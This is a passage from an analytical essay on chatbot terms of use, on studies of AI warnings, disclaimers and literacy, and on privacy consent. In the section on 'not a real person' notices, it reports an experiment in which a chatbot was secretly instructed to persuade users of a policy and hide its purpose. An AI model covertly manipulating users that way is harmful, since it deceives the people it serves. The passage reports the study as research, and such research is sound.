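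The same distinction applies to an example that opens their article. Taylor Swift fans protested over the alleged use of AI in one of her music videos, and Maitra and colleagues regard this as a symptom of moralising about individual use. But Swift is hardly an ordinary user, since she sells to millions, and customers who complain to a seller about how she makes her product are applying commercial pressure. Their worry applies much better to the nearly half of American workers who, they report, hide their use of AI to avoid being judged, because shaming a colleague puts no pressure on the company that sold the tool.

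### How far the argument carries over to AI

Maitra and colleagues argue that companies present AI's harms as a matter of users' virtue, even though users can do little about those harms and the products themselves make restraint harder. They also argue that focusing on users' morals leaves less room for political debate about companies. They conclude that governments should put the burden back on companies through compensation, product recalls and rules on design.

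What companies publish supports the first premise. The second holds for energy, where one person's savings are trivial, but less well for a harm such as a false citation, which the user can often catch. The evidence given for the third is that some chatbots end an answer by suggesting another question. That is a fair observation about design, but it doesn't show how much longer people stay or how many would have left otherwise.

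The fourth premise, that individual and systemic accounts are often mutually exclusive because public debate has limited room, is the weakest as stated. The experiments show only a partial loss of support, which honest information can reverse.

Their conclusion would hold even if being told to use AI responsibly had no effect on people's support for regulation. A fifteen-year-old could still use a companion app that had no effective age check, and only the company or the law could change that. Haddon could likewise argue for safer steering columns without showing that driving lessons made people complacent. He only had to show that some drivers would always crash and that a better column would save many of them.

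## What chatbot terms of use make users answer for

Someone who ignores the advice to "Check important info" has not broken a promise, but the terms of use turn much of that advice into a contract. Anyone who uses ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude has agreed, usually without reading the terms, to check the chatbot's answers and to bear most of the loss if they are wrong.

### A contract, clause by clause

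Suppose a woman in Ohio pays $20 a month for ChatGPT. She asks it to write an online review of the builder who ruined her kitchen, and it adds a false claim that he was convicted of fraud. She posts the review, the builder loses work, and he sues her for defamation. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside Europe, largely determine what she can expect from the company.

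OpenAI forbids "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", including violating someone's rights, bypassing safety measures and passing off the chatbot's writing as human. A false accusation probably violates the builder's rights, and a review posted under her own name may break the last rule. She has therefore breached the contract without meaning to. OpenAI has used users' breaches to defend itself in lawsuits, and can do the same if she makes a claim.

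She also promises that she has the rights to whatever she types or uploads. If she pasted in the builder's private emails, she is responsible for any complaints about them. This clause is easy to defend, because she chose to share the emails and OpenAI had no way to ask the builder.

The clause on outputs is harder to defend. OpenAI makes her "responsible for Content", which it defines as both her inputs and the chatbot's outputs. She must evaluate the answer for accuracy before using or sharing it. In return she owns the text, so she both owns the false conviction and is responsible for it. The builder, who never agreed to the terms, can still sue OpenAI as well as her.

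OpenAI provides the service "as is". When a business sells something, the law often adds unwritten promises that the product is of decent quality and suits its purpose. The words "as is" remove those promises as far as the law allows. OpenAI made no promise that ChatGPT would be accurate, so a user can't complain that the company broke one.

If she still has a valid claim, the terms cap what she can recover. OpenAI excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, and limits the rest to what she paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. She could recover at most $240, which would pay for little of a defamation lawyer's time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts only six months of payments, with the same $100 minimum, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

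An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from legal claims. If the builder sued the company instead of her, an indemnity would let the company recover its losses from her. OpenAI requires one only from businesses and organisations. Microsoft (2025) requires one from every user of its Copilot chatbot, for any claim "arising from or relating to your use of Copilot", including legal fees. The clause has no upper limit. A company might hesitate to enforce such a clause against an ordinary customer, but she has agreed to terms that allow it.

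A user is more likely to face the suspension clause than any of the others, because OpenAI can enforce it without going to court. It can close her account if it determines that she broke the terms or that her use could harm somebody, and she can appeal to its support team. To take a dispute further, she must go individually to a private arbitrator, unless the claim suits a small claims court or she opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. She can't join a class action.

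Much of this is ordinary in software contracts. A word processor may come with the same disclaimer and cap, but a chatbot can generate false statements about people, such as criminal convictions they don't have.

### Six services compared

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how common such clauses are for a consumer in the European Union. They chose two services from large technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from newer American firms (ChatGPT and Claude) and two from outside the United States (Mistral's Le Chat, from France, and DeepSeek, from China). They saved all 21 documents that made up the services' contracts on 6 November 2025. They then examined each service's terms using 59 questions on matters such as quality promises, prohibited content and who is liable for what.

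Four people read the terms, with a different pair for each service. The readers in each pair worked separately and then compared answers. They differed on 86 points, and one of the four, who had experience with legal terms, settled each one with the pair. Copilot accounted for 24 of the differences, DeepSeek for 23, and Le Chat, whose terms fit on a single page, for two. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page, and the team found the terms through a web search. If trained readers with a codebook miss clauses, a customer who just wants to start chatting is unlikely to find them all.

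All six companies made users solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the rules, and liable for both, particularly when a third party complains. None accepted liability for outputs or promised any level of accuracy, even to paying customers. None told users how to meet their responsibility. All six could suspend or end the contract over a violation, but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty. Mistral also barred its "customer" from reporting a serious incident to the authorities unless AI law required it, and did not exempt consumers.

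Pandit and colleagues found a lack of guidance partly because they left out help pages and other documents outside the contract. OpenAI's advice to treat answers as a first draft is on such a page, and Microsoft (2026) publishes a "Transparency Note" to help individuals understand how Copilot works. The researchers reply, reasonably, that finding these pages is another job for the user.

A table of ticks and crosses also hides differences in wording. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* commit the company to "reasonable skill and care" and make it responsible for losses that its breach causes or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, preserve its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. They make users responsible for inputs and for actions that Claude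 takes on their behalf, and tell them not to rely on outputs without confirming them. No company expressly accepted liability for what its chatbot writes, but a European user with a good claim may still have some remedy.

### How much does a prompt decide?

Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot fulfil the duty over outputs, because they do not control them. The company chooses the training data and trains the model. It also adds a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives with the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. A user who gets a forbidden answer can only reword the message and try again. Trying to find out how the model works would break the contract, since every company except Google explicitly bans reverse engineering. Users also can't see how the filters decide whether a message is acceptable.

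The companies' own terms support this argument. OpenAI attributes inaccurate output to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", which is a property of the model. Microsoft warns that people who send similar prompts may get different responses, and that Copilot may offer responses unasked. All six services can also change without notice, so a prompt that worked in March may produce a bad response in April.

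But how much the prompt contributes varies a great deal with the request. A man who asks for a threatening letter to his ex-wife has decided nearly everything that matters, and the model only supplies the wording. The woman with the ruined kitchen decided the subject and the angry tone, while the model supplied the conviction. Someone who asks how many tablets to take has decided only the topic. The researchers say that nobody can state definitively whether the input or the model caused a given violation. That seems too pessimistic for requests at either end of the range. For those in between, a company could estimate the model's share by running the same prompt a thousand times. A user who tried this with a script would violate OpenAI's ban on extracting output automatically.

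What the user does with the answer also matters. The woman could not stop ChatGPT from inventing a conviction, but she could have asked herself where the claim came from and left it out. It is fair to expect this of anyone who publishes an accusation. Such checking does not help when the harm comes from the conversation itself. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) contrasts people who generate self-harm material to spread it with vulnerable people who ask a model for help hurting themselves. Holding the first group responsible may be workable, but the second group needs protection from the output.

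The contracts make little allowance for this difference. X, the social network, assigned responsibility just as broadly when it blamed only users for child sexual abuse material made with the chatbot Grok. Most of the researchers' objection would not apply to a clause that made people responsible for what they ask for and what they choose to publish, and left the company responsible for the rest.

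### What business customers get

Some business customers get better terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 documents that govern nine AI coding tools, as published online in February 2026. Two researchers read them independently and found much the same exchange as in the chatbot contracts. The programmer owns the code and is responsible for whether it works and is legal. Several companies, including Replit, Cursor and JetBrains, also require users to indemnify them against various claims.

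Treude compares these with two other arrangements, Anthropic's cap and an indemnity from OpenAI. The cap comes from Anthropic's consumer terms, so it isn't evidence of how businesses are treated. The indemnity is, because OpenAI is the one promising to pay.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the company covers claims that its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. This applies to customers on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans and to those who connect their own software to its models through an API (a programming interface), but not to people with ordinary subscriptions.

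The protection covers only intellectual property, so it would not help a firm whose chatbot libels a builder. It lapses if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or if the customer altered it or combined it with another company's products, as programmers routinely do with generated code. It also lapses if the customer switched off or ignored OpenAI's relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This last condition is a good model for a user's duty because it requires something definite that the customer can do, and the customer gets protection for doing it. Consumers have an open-ended duty to check everything and get no such protection.

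Bargaining power probably explains part of this. Klyman notes that corporate customers may negotiate their terms, while individuals have to accept what they are offered. But that can't be the whole explanation, since a lone programmer can be an API customer. OpenAI may want to reassure buyers who worry about copyright suits. A small shop that runs on an ordinary ChatGPT account does worst, because it has to indemnify OpenAI and gets no indemnity in return.

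### The case for acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy is a developer's list of uses that its customers must avoid, and most chatbot contracts include one. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic had the most, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the fewest, with six. Misinformation and harassment appeared in 26 policies each, child sexual abuse material and other harm to children in 21, and weapons in only seven. All 30 developers banned illegal content in general, so policies that don't name these harms may still cover them. But the omissions suggest that some companies were thinking about their reputations as much as about the worst harms.

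Developers have a reasonable case for these lists. A company needs grounds for closing a fraudster's account, and a written rule gives honest users fair notice of what is prohibited. The lists have also shaped the products. OpenAI removed some material that violated its policies from the training data for GPT-4, then its main model, and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice, so a rule addressed to users also worked as a system-level measure. Companies with legal departments tend to obey such rules even when nobody monitors them, which matters most for models that customers download and run on their own machines.

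The effect on individuals is weaker. Klyman thinks the policies are unlikely to change the average user's behaviour much, and sees them as a way to move responsibility and liability from developers to users. It was also unclear how developers enforced the policies. Of the 14 developers in a transparency exercise, ten disclosed some details of enforcement and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google reported that it had never taken action under its generative AI policy.

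These figures are from 2024 and companies may enforce more now, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Banning fraud is sensible whether or not the company also builds a model that refuses to help with it. The ban becomes an excuse only when the company offers it in place of that safeguard.

### Which clauses European law may void

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that a business drafts in advance and a consumer cannot negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and duties, to the consumer's detriment. Good faith includes not exploiting the consumer's inexperience or weak bargaining position. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands.

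The directive also lists terms that may be unfair. Pandit and colleagues match three of them to chatbot contracts:

- One entry concerns terms that limit a consumer's rights when the service is inadequate, which puts the blanket disclaimers of quality at risk.
- Another concerns changes to the service without a valid reason. An urgent security fix would presumably qualify as valid, while quietly swapping in a cheaper model might not.
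- A third concerns terms that let the seller alone decide whether the service matches the contract. Since the companies state no standard of quality, the researchers argue, a consumer has nothing to hold against the company's verdict.

They are firmest about DeepSeek's clause, which applied only Chinese law and sent disputes to China. They call it unfair, but describe most of the others as only "potentially" unfair.

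A clause making users responsible for outputs does not match any of those three entries, so it would be unfair only if it failed the general test. The researchers argue that the company controls the model and the filters while the consumer carries the liability, and this is a reasonable case for imbalance. An unlimited indemnity from a consumer looks at least as open to challenge. The clause on inputs and the ban on illegal uses look safe, because they ask people to answer for their own choices.

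Companies protect themselves with phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law", which keep a clause in force wherever it is valid but leave consumers to work out where that is. Pandit and colleagues point out that few consumers have a lawyer on retainer. A clause that a court would strike out can still deter someone who believes it is valid.

A comparison of OpenAI's two contracts, which cover much the same chatbot, suggests that European users already benefit from the stricter law. OpenAI's American terms cap its liability to the woman in Ohio at $240 and send her claim to a private arbitrator. Its European terms apply the cap and the indemnity only to business use, and a consumer in Lyon can sue in her local court. She could argue that a loss from a wrong answer was foreseeable, since OpenAI warned her that answers might be wrong. OpenAI would reply that she had agreed to check them,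 and she might lose, but a court would hear her case.

### Changes since November 2025

The division of responsibility has barely changed since Pandit and colleagues saved their copies. They report that Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI updated some of their terms or policies soon afterwards, and that a preliminary look found several of the same problems. OpenAI's current terms for users outside Europe, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contain the disclaimer and the $100 minimum described above. ConductAtlas found that Anthropic's October 2025 terms were still in effect in May 2026. Microsoft revised the general agreement covering its consumer products in September, and its summary of notable changes (Microsoft, 2026) includes nothing on indemnities or limits to liability.

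Microsoft was embarrassed in 2026 when users noticed that its terms described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", even as the company was building it into Windows. A spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. The promise did not cover the indemnity a few lines below, which could cost a user far more than the entertainment clause.

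The newer clauses concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking a table or editing files. Microsoft makes users "solely responsible" for whatever Copilot does at their request, and for the consequences. OpenAI makes them responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf, and for "oversight appropriate to the task", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. Treude observes that such contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent decided on its own. The woman in Ohio could at least read her review before posting it. If she had told an agent to write and post it, the false conviction could have been online before she saw it, and she would still be responsible for it under these terms.

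## Whether warnings and AI literacy change what users do

Terms of use require people to check a chatbot's answers, but most users get no help with this beyond a line of small print. This arrangement would be easier to defend if people who read "ChatGPT can make mistakes" then caught more mistakes. Several research teams have tested warnings on chatbot users, and their results seem to conflict, mainly because the teams measured different things.

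### From notice to action

For a warning to work, people must notice it, understand it, regard it as relevant to their decision and be able to act on it, according to earlier research summarised in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026). Even if four in five of those who reach each step get past it, only about two in five people complete all four.

Getting users to notice a warning is the easiest part, at least at first. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that 97.8% of people who had seen a label identifying a chatbot as AI could recall it afterwards. But the label appeared on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout it, and each person had only one short chat. A line that stays under the text box for a year probably gets less attention, because people stop noticing text that never changes.

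Most people also understand the message, because they already knew that generative AI can make mistakes. In May 2025, researchers at Google and the Ad Council, which had helped make the 1971 litter advertisement, surveyed 1,503 American adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does.

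This knowledge has less effect when people have to apply it to the answer in front of them. They can find reasons to think the risk applies to someone else. One participant in a later experiment, shown examples of bad chatbot advice, suggested that his results were better because he paid $20 a month for ChatGPT.

Acting on the warning is harder still for someone who, like the man with epilepsy, asked because he didn't know the answer. He can ring a pharmacist, but then he has gained little by asking the app. A respondent in the Google and Ad Council survey complained that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI", and others wanted instructions on how to check. About 11% of those who described their habits said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew, a habit that misses wrong answers that seem plausible.

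A permanent notice also cannot show even diligent users which answers are more likely to be wrong, because it appears under every answer. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. With the notice, each answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the company instead flagged 60 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 90 of the right ones, a flagged answer would be wrong 40% of the time and an unflagged one about 5% of the time. Even this mediocre flag would help users choose which answers to check, but only the company, or someone else who can detect likely errors, can provide it.

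### Trust, reliance and confidence

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual one. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", under sample conversations about health. The other four groups first worked through cards that each named a risk, showed an example of a chatbot's reply and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and half of these groups also received an explanation of how the models produce such errors.

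The cards reduced trust in AI for health information. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 in the group that saw only the usual line and 2.73 in the groups that read the cards, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = -0.45). That is substantial for a few minutes' reading. Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones, while the explanations of how models work made no clear difference.

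Zhou and colleagues also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, but average confidence did not change significantly (3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them). In written comments, participants often concluded that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

With the cards, confidence rose only among participants who did well on a short test of AI knowledge, and it fell among those who disliked effortful thinking. Lower confidence may be an improvement for some users. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident in their own judgment, so if the cards made such people less confident, that may have been a good result. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers ran at least ten of them, so some of the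 results could be flukes. The link between knowledge and confidence (p = .001) would survive a correction for the number of comparisons, but the corresponding result for trust (p = .033) would not.

The experiment cannot show whether the usual line works, because every group saw it. It also measured opinions without asking anyone to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did measure those decisions. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in another. Participants answered, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong. Some people saw only the advice, while others also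 saw a sentence asking them to verify it and adapt it to their problem.

Bo and colleagues measured how well people told good advice from bad by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. They counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. On the logic questions, people who saw plain advice followed it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.17. With the disclaimer, the figures were 71% and 44%, a ratio of 1.62.

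This is good evidence that a single sentence can improve people's judgment, though the result was only just significant (p = .04) and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. The conditions were also favourable. Unlike the man with epilepsy, participants had already worked out their own answer. They could earn a bonus for being right, and they saw the disclaimer only a few times.

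Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) tested changes to a model's answers rather than warnings. In their study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model whose replies the researchers had prepared. When a reply gave no explanation, adding links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Self-contradictory explanations were an exception, as people agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

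Designers, not users, decide whether a chatbot shows its sources or gives fluent reasons for a false answer. In this experiment, those choices affected how often people accepted false answers. Theta's sources were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, so the benefit of showing sources in real products will depend on the quality of the links.

These results are consistent if we distinguish between trust, reliance and confidence. Trust is an attitude towards a system, reliance is what a person does with a particular answer, and confidence is how sure the person feels. Somebody can distrust chatbots and still accept an answer because it sounds right and checking it takes effort. Lower trust can also backfire, since a person who is more skeptical of every answer will reject some good advice along with the bad. When Bo and colleagues highlighted the words that the model was least certain of,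 people resisted bad advice more often but also seemed to ignore more good advice. To do better, people need something that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, such as sources, because a general warning can't do this.

### What people report and what they do

Users reported more checking of AI answers in one survey than an experiment recorded. In the Google and Ad Council survey, 75% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking said they did it at least sometimes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, though each saw four answers with links. When an answer was wrong, participants reached the right one 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Those who clicked were still usually wrong, and some of the gap may reflect other differences between people who click and people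 who don't.

*Safety Nudges* studied 45 people's everyday chatbot use. A browser extension sent each chatbot reply to another company's model, which checked it for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and invented facts. For one week the extension recorded these problems silently, and for another it showed them to participants. Afterwards, 44 participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. In their next message after a flagged reply, participants challenged it, corrected it, asked for sources or checked a fact in 8.7% of cases when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, an increase that was not statistically significant.

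The logs would not have recorded checks made in another tab, and the study had no separate control group. But participants also reported verifying important information a little less often, if anything, during the week with visible flags. Some treated the tool as a safety net, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That would be reasonable if the flags were accurate, but the auditing model flagged about 44% of all replies in the second week, and of the flags they rated, participants found roughly a third unhelpful.

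Todkar's small survey gives good reason to distrust what people say about warnings. Todkar asked 52 people to read short pieces of advice and rate, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 for disclaimers in bold type and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer at all.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

Chatbots can also put a warning in the reply itself, where it is harder to overlook. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 onwards and counted the answers that included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Questions about drug safety and interactions,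 the category closest to the epilepsy patient's question, had the lowest rate over the whole period, at 2.5%.

The fall in disclaimers is real, but the study measured it narrowly. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they tested the models through a programming interface, which leaves out any notice on the chatbot's own page. Their summary figure for medical images, a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, is also hard to reconcile with their finding that one 2025 model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, attached a disclaimer to 68.8% of its replies about chest X-rays.

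*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often models advise users to consult a professional, which Sharma and colleagues did not count. Of 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, 85% gave this advice, but only 11% contained a disclaimer about the model's qualifications. A language model did the counting. When human coders checked a sample, they found the advice in 74% of answers, compared with the language model's 85%. The two studies used different questions and methods, so the 11% does not show that disclaimers have become more common again. More than half of the models included a disclaimer in under 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

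Replacing "I am not a doctor" with "talk to a doctor" is arguably an improvement, because it tells the patient what to do. But a recommendation that appears in nearly every answer has the same weakness as a permanent notice. Flathers and colleagues found this advice in 95% of answers to people who described their own problem or a relative's, whatever the condition. The share fell to 66% when the same case was written in the clipped style of a clinician's notes, and those answers more often included doses. A model cannot verify that the writer is a clinician, so a patient who copies that style may lose some of the protection.

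### "Not a real person"

Notices on companion apps, such as Character.ai's statement that its characters are not real people, address a different risk, that users will mistake a chatbot for a human. Few users seem to make that mistake. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. At least 98% of them knew it was an AI, including those who saw no label, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

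Labelling the chatbot as a machine made no difference to its influence. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion, and the order to hide its purpose. Their support shifted by only 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. Learning the chatbot's purpose, which people couldn't have guessed, apparently helped them resist it.

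The EU's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI began to apply in August 2026, a few days after the experiment ended. California and New York go further for companion chatbots and require reminders every three hours in long conversations, though California requires them only for users the company knows to be minors. These reminders could help by interrupting a long session, but they add little information. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.ai chatbot. The *New York Times* reported that he knew the chatbot wasn't a person, and that a message above the chat reminded him that everything the characters said was made up.

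Zhou and colleagues offer a little more evidence that warnings do not weaken this kind of attachment. Their cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but hardly changed that preference for emotional companionship. Warnings about accuracy are irrelevant to someone who wants company and finds it. A notice about purpose might work better, such as one disclosing that the company designed a character to prolong conversations. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested political persuasion in a single sitting, and a lonely teenager may not react as their participants did.

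### What phishing training achieved

Employers have spent two decades teaching people to spot another kind of convincing falsehood, the phishing email, which imitates a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. This training is a useful comparison because employers can record who clicks. In one of the largest trials, published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked on a link received a short lesson, except those in a control group.

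Training barely helped, as failure rates in the trained and untrained groups differed by less than two percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson. The content of the email mattered far more. Under 2% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

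Other trials are more favourable. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that simulated emails with immediate feedback reduced susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. It acknowledges that its design did not remove every confounding factor, and many employees were away in the summer and left emails unopened. The method of teaching may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier field experiment with 355 students and staff at a university, in which people given mindfulness training were less susceptible than those given a set of rules or no training.

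The comparison with chatbots is inexact, since a phishing email comes from a criminal and most chatbot errors occur in an otherwise useful service. Chatbot users also have a harder time spotting errors, because a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer looks just like a right one, while a suspicious email often has a strange address or a link that leads to the wrong place.

### AI literacy as policy

AI literacy is the knowledge a person needs to judge what an AI system can do and when to trust it. It should help more than a warning because people can apply it to each new answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right one, and people with more digital literacy were more likely to find it. But people who are already literate may differ from others in many ways,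 including schooling and patience, so this does not show that a course would have the same effect.

Fewer trials have tested teaching, and one that measured behaviour had discouraging results. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave a random half of a small group of Estonian high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations about 52% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations. A short text is a weak test of education, and a term of practice in finding errors might work better. Zhou and colleagues note that tutorials on machine learning have sometimes reduced over-reliance, though the effects vary between tasks and users.

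European law-makers acted before this evidence was available. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, in the form that first applied in February 2025, required providers and deployers of AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. The duty fell on organisations, which can adapt the training to the job and pay people for the time it takes. A hospital, for example, can teach its nurses the typical errors of the system they use. In its guidance, the European Commission warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, but it did not require employers to measure what staff had learned.

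In November 2025 the Commission proposed softening the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce the burden on business. The draft would replace companies' obligation to provide the training with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage it, making the training voluntary for employers.

Both the original Article 4 and the Commission's draft concern people who use AI at work or on an organisation's behalf. Article 4 did not require OpenAI to teach anything to a customer who asks ChatGPT about epilepsy tablets at home, so it left out the people with the least support in checking answers. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI systems, but the original duty to train did not extend to them.

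### The case for warnings

Warnings impose almost no burden and leave adults free to decide for themselves. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested was one sentence long and did not noticeably slow people down. A chatbot that refused every question about medicines would protect the man with epilepsy, but it would also frustrate a nurse checking a routine fact and a patient trying to understand a leaflet. Even a small effect is worth having when so many people use chatbots. Honesty is also a reason to warn people, even if nobody changes their behaviour, and the law may require a company to disclose a risk it knows about.

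Some warnings work very well. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Firefox users continued to the page after only about a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users after about a quarter. But Chrome users ignored around 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, and those warnings often appeared on harmless sites.

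The malware warning filled the screen, appeared rarely, concerned one particular page and let the user escape easily by going back. This was possible because browser companies and their partners search the web for dangerous pages and keep a list, so the user never has to work out whether a page contains malware. A chatbot company could do something similar for questions about doses by detecting the question, withholding the number and offering a pharmacist's telephone line, though the user would still have to call.

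## Why consent, settings and parental controls give limited protection

Unlike warnings, settings let users change how a product works. A ChatGPT user can switch off the chatbot's memory, keep conversations out of OpenAI's training data, or limit what their teenager can see. These settings are useful, but they mostly protect people who know about them and take the trouble to use them. American privacy law has relied on people to make the same kind of effort since the late 1990s, so there is a long record of how well this works.

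### Five obstacles to managing one's own privacy

The American law professor Daniel Solove coined the term *privacy self-management* for protecting privacy by informing each person and leaving the choices to them. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he called it a necessary part of any privacy law but argued that it cannot give people meaningful control over their data. People know too little, biases skew their choices, they deal with too many companies, harmless-looking facts can become revealing when combined later, and nobody can judge the harms in advance.

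The most obvious obstacle is that few people read privacy policies and many misunderstand what having one means. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a Pew survey in which 52% of people wrongly believed that a privacy policy guarantees the company keeps everything it collects confidential. Shorter policies leave out details that matter, and when the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar tested simpler versions, people understood them no better.

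Chatbot users who do read the privacy policy may still not learn how their data is used. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from six American developers, including six from OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. In nearly every case, the main privacy policy left out something that another document disclosed. Amazon's policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot.

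Even well-informed people tend to give too much weight to immediate benefits. Solove imagines a retailer offering a shopper a 10% discount in return for tracking what she looks at. She isn't buying anything embarrassing today, so she accepts within seconds. The discount is certain, while any harm depends on what she looks at next year and what an algorithm infers from it.

Companies can skew the choice further through defaults, because most people never change them. All six developers appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default, and Pandit and colleagues found the same practice in chatbot terms for European consumers. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues think is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. Anthropic used to train on conversations only if users agreed, but in September 2025 it began to do so unless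 they refused. It keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses and for five years otherwise. Business customers usually get the opposite default, which suggests that a chatbot can work well without training on its customers' conversations.

People who leave a privacy setting unchanged may still care about privacy. Solove (2021) argues that a decision about particular data in a particular context reveals little about how much someone values privacy in general, and calls inferring one from the other a leap in logic. Anthropic's change supports him. A Claude user who never touched the training setting had their chats left out of the training data before September 2025 and included afterwards, though their concern for privacy had not changed.

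### How long would it take to read everything?

The number of companies is an obstacle in itself. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated in 2008 how long an American internet user would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year:

hours per year = sites visited × words per policy ÷ words read per minute ÷ 60

McDonald and Cranor put the number of sites a person visits in a year at 1,462, the typical privacy policy at 2,514 words and reading speed at 250 words a minute. Each policy would therefore take about ten minutes to read, and all of them would take 244 hours a year (range 181 to 304), or 40 minutes a day. (The article's conclusion gives 201 hours, which Solove repeats, but that figure does not follow from these inputs.) The number of sites is the least certain input, because they had to scale it up from weekly and monthly counts.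 But even a third of their total would be 81 hours, more than the 26 hours that an American taxpayer then spent on a federal income tax return.

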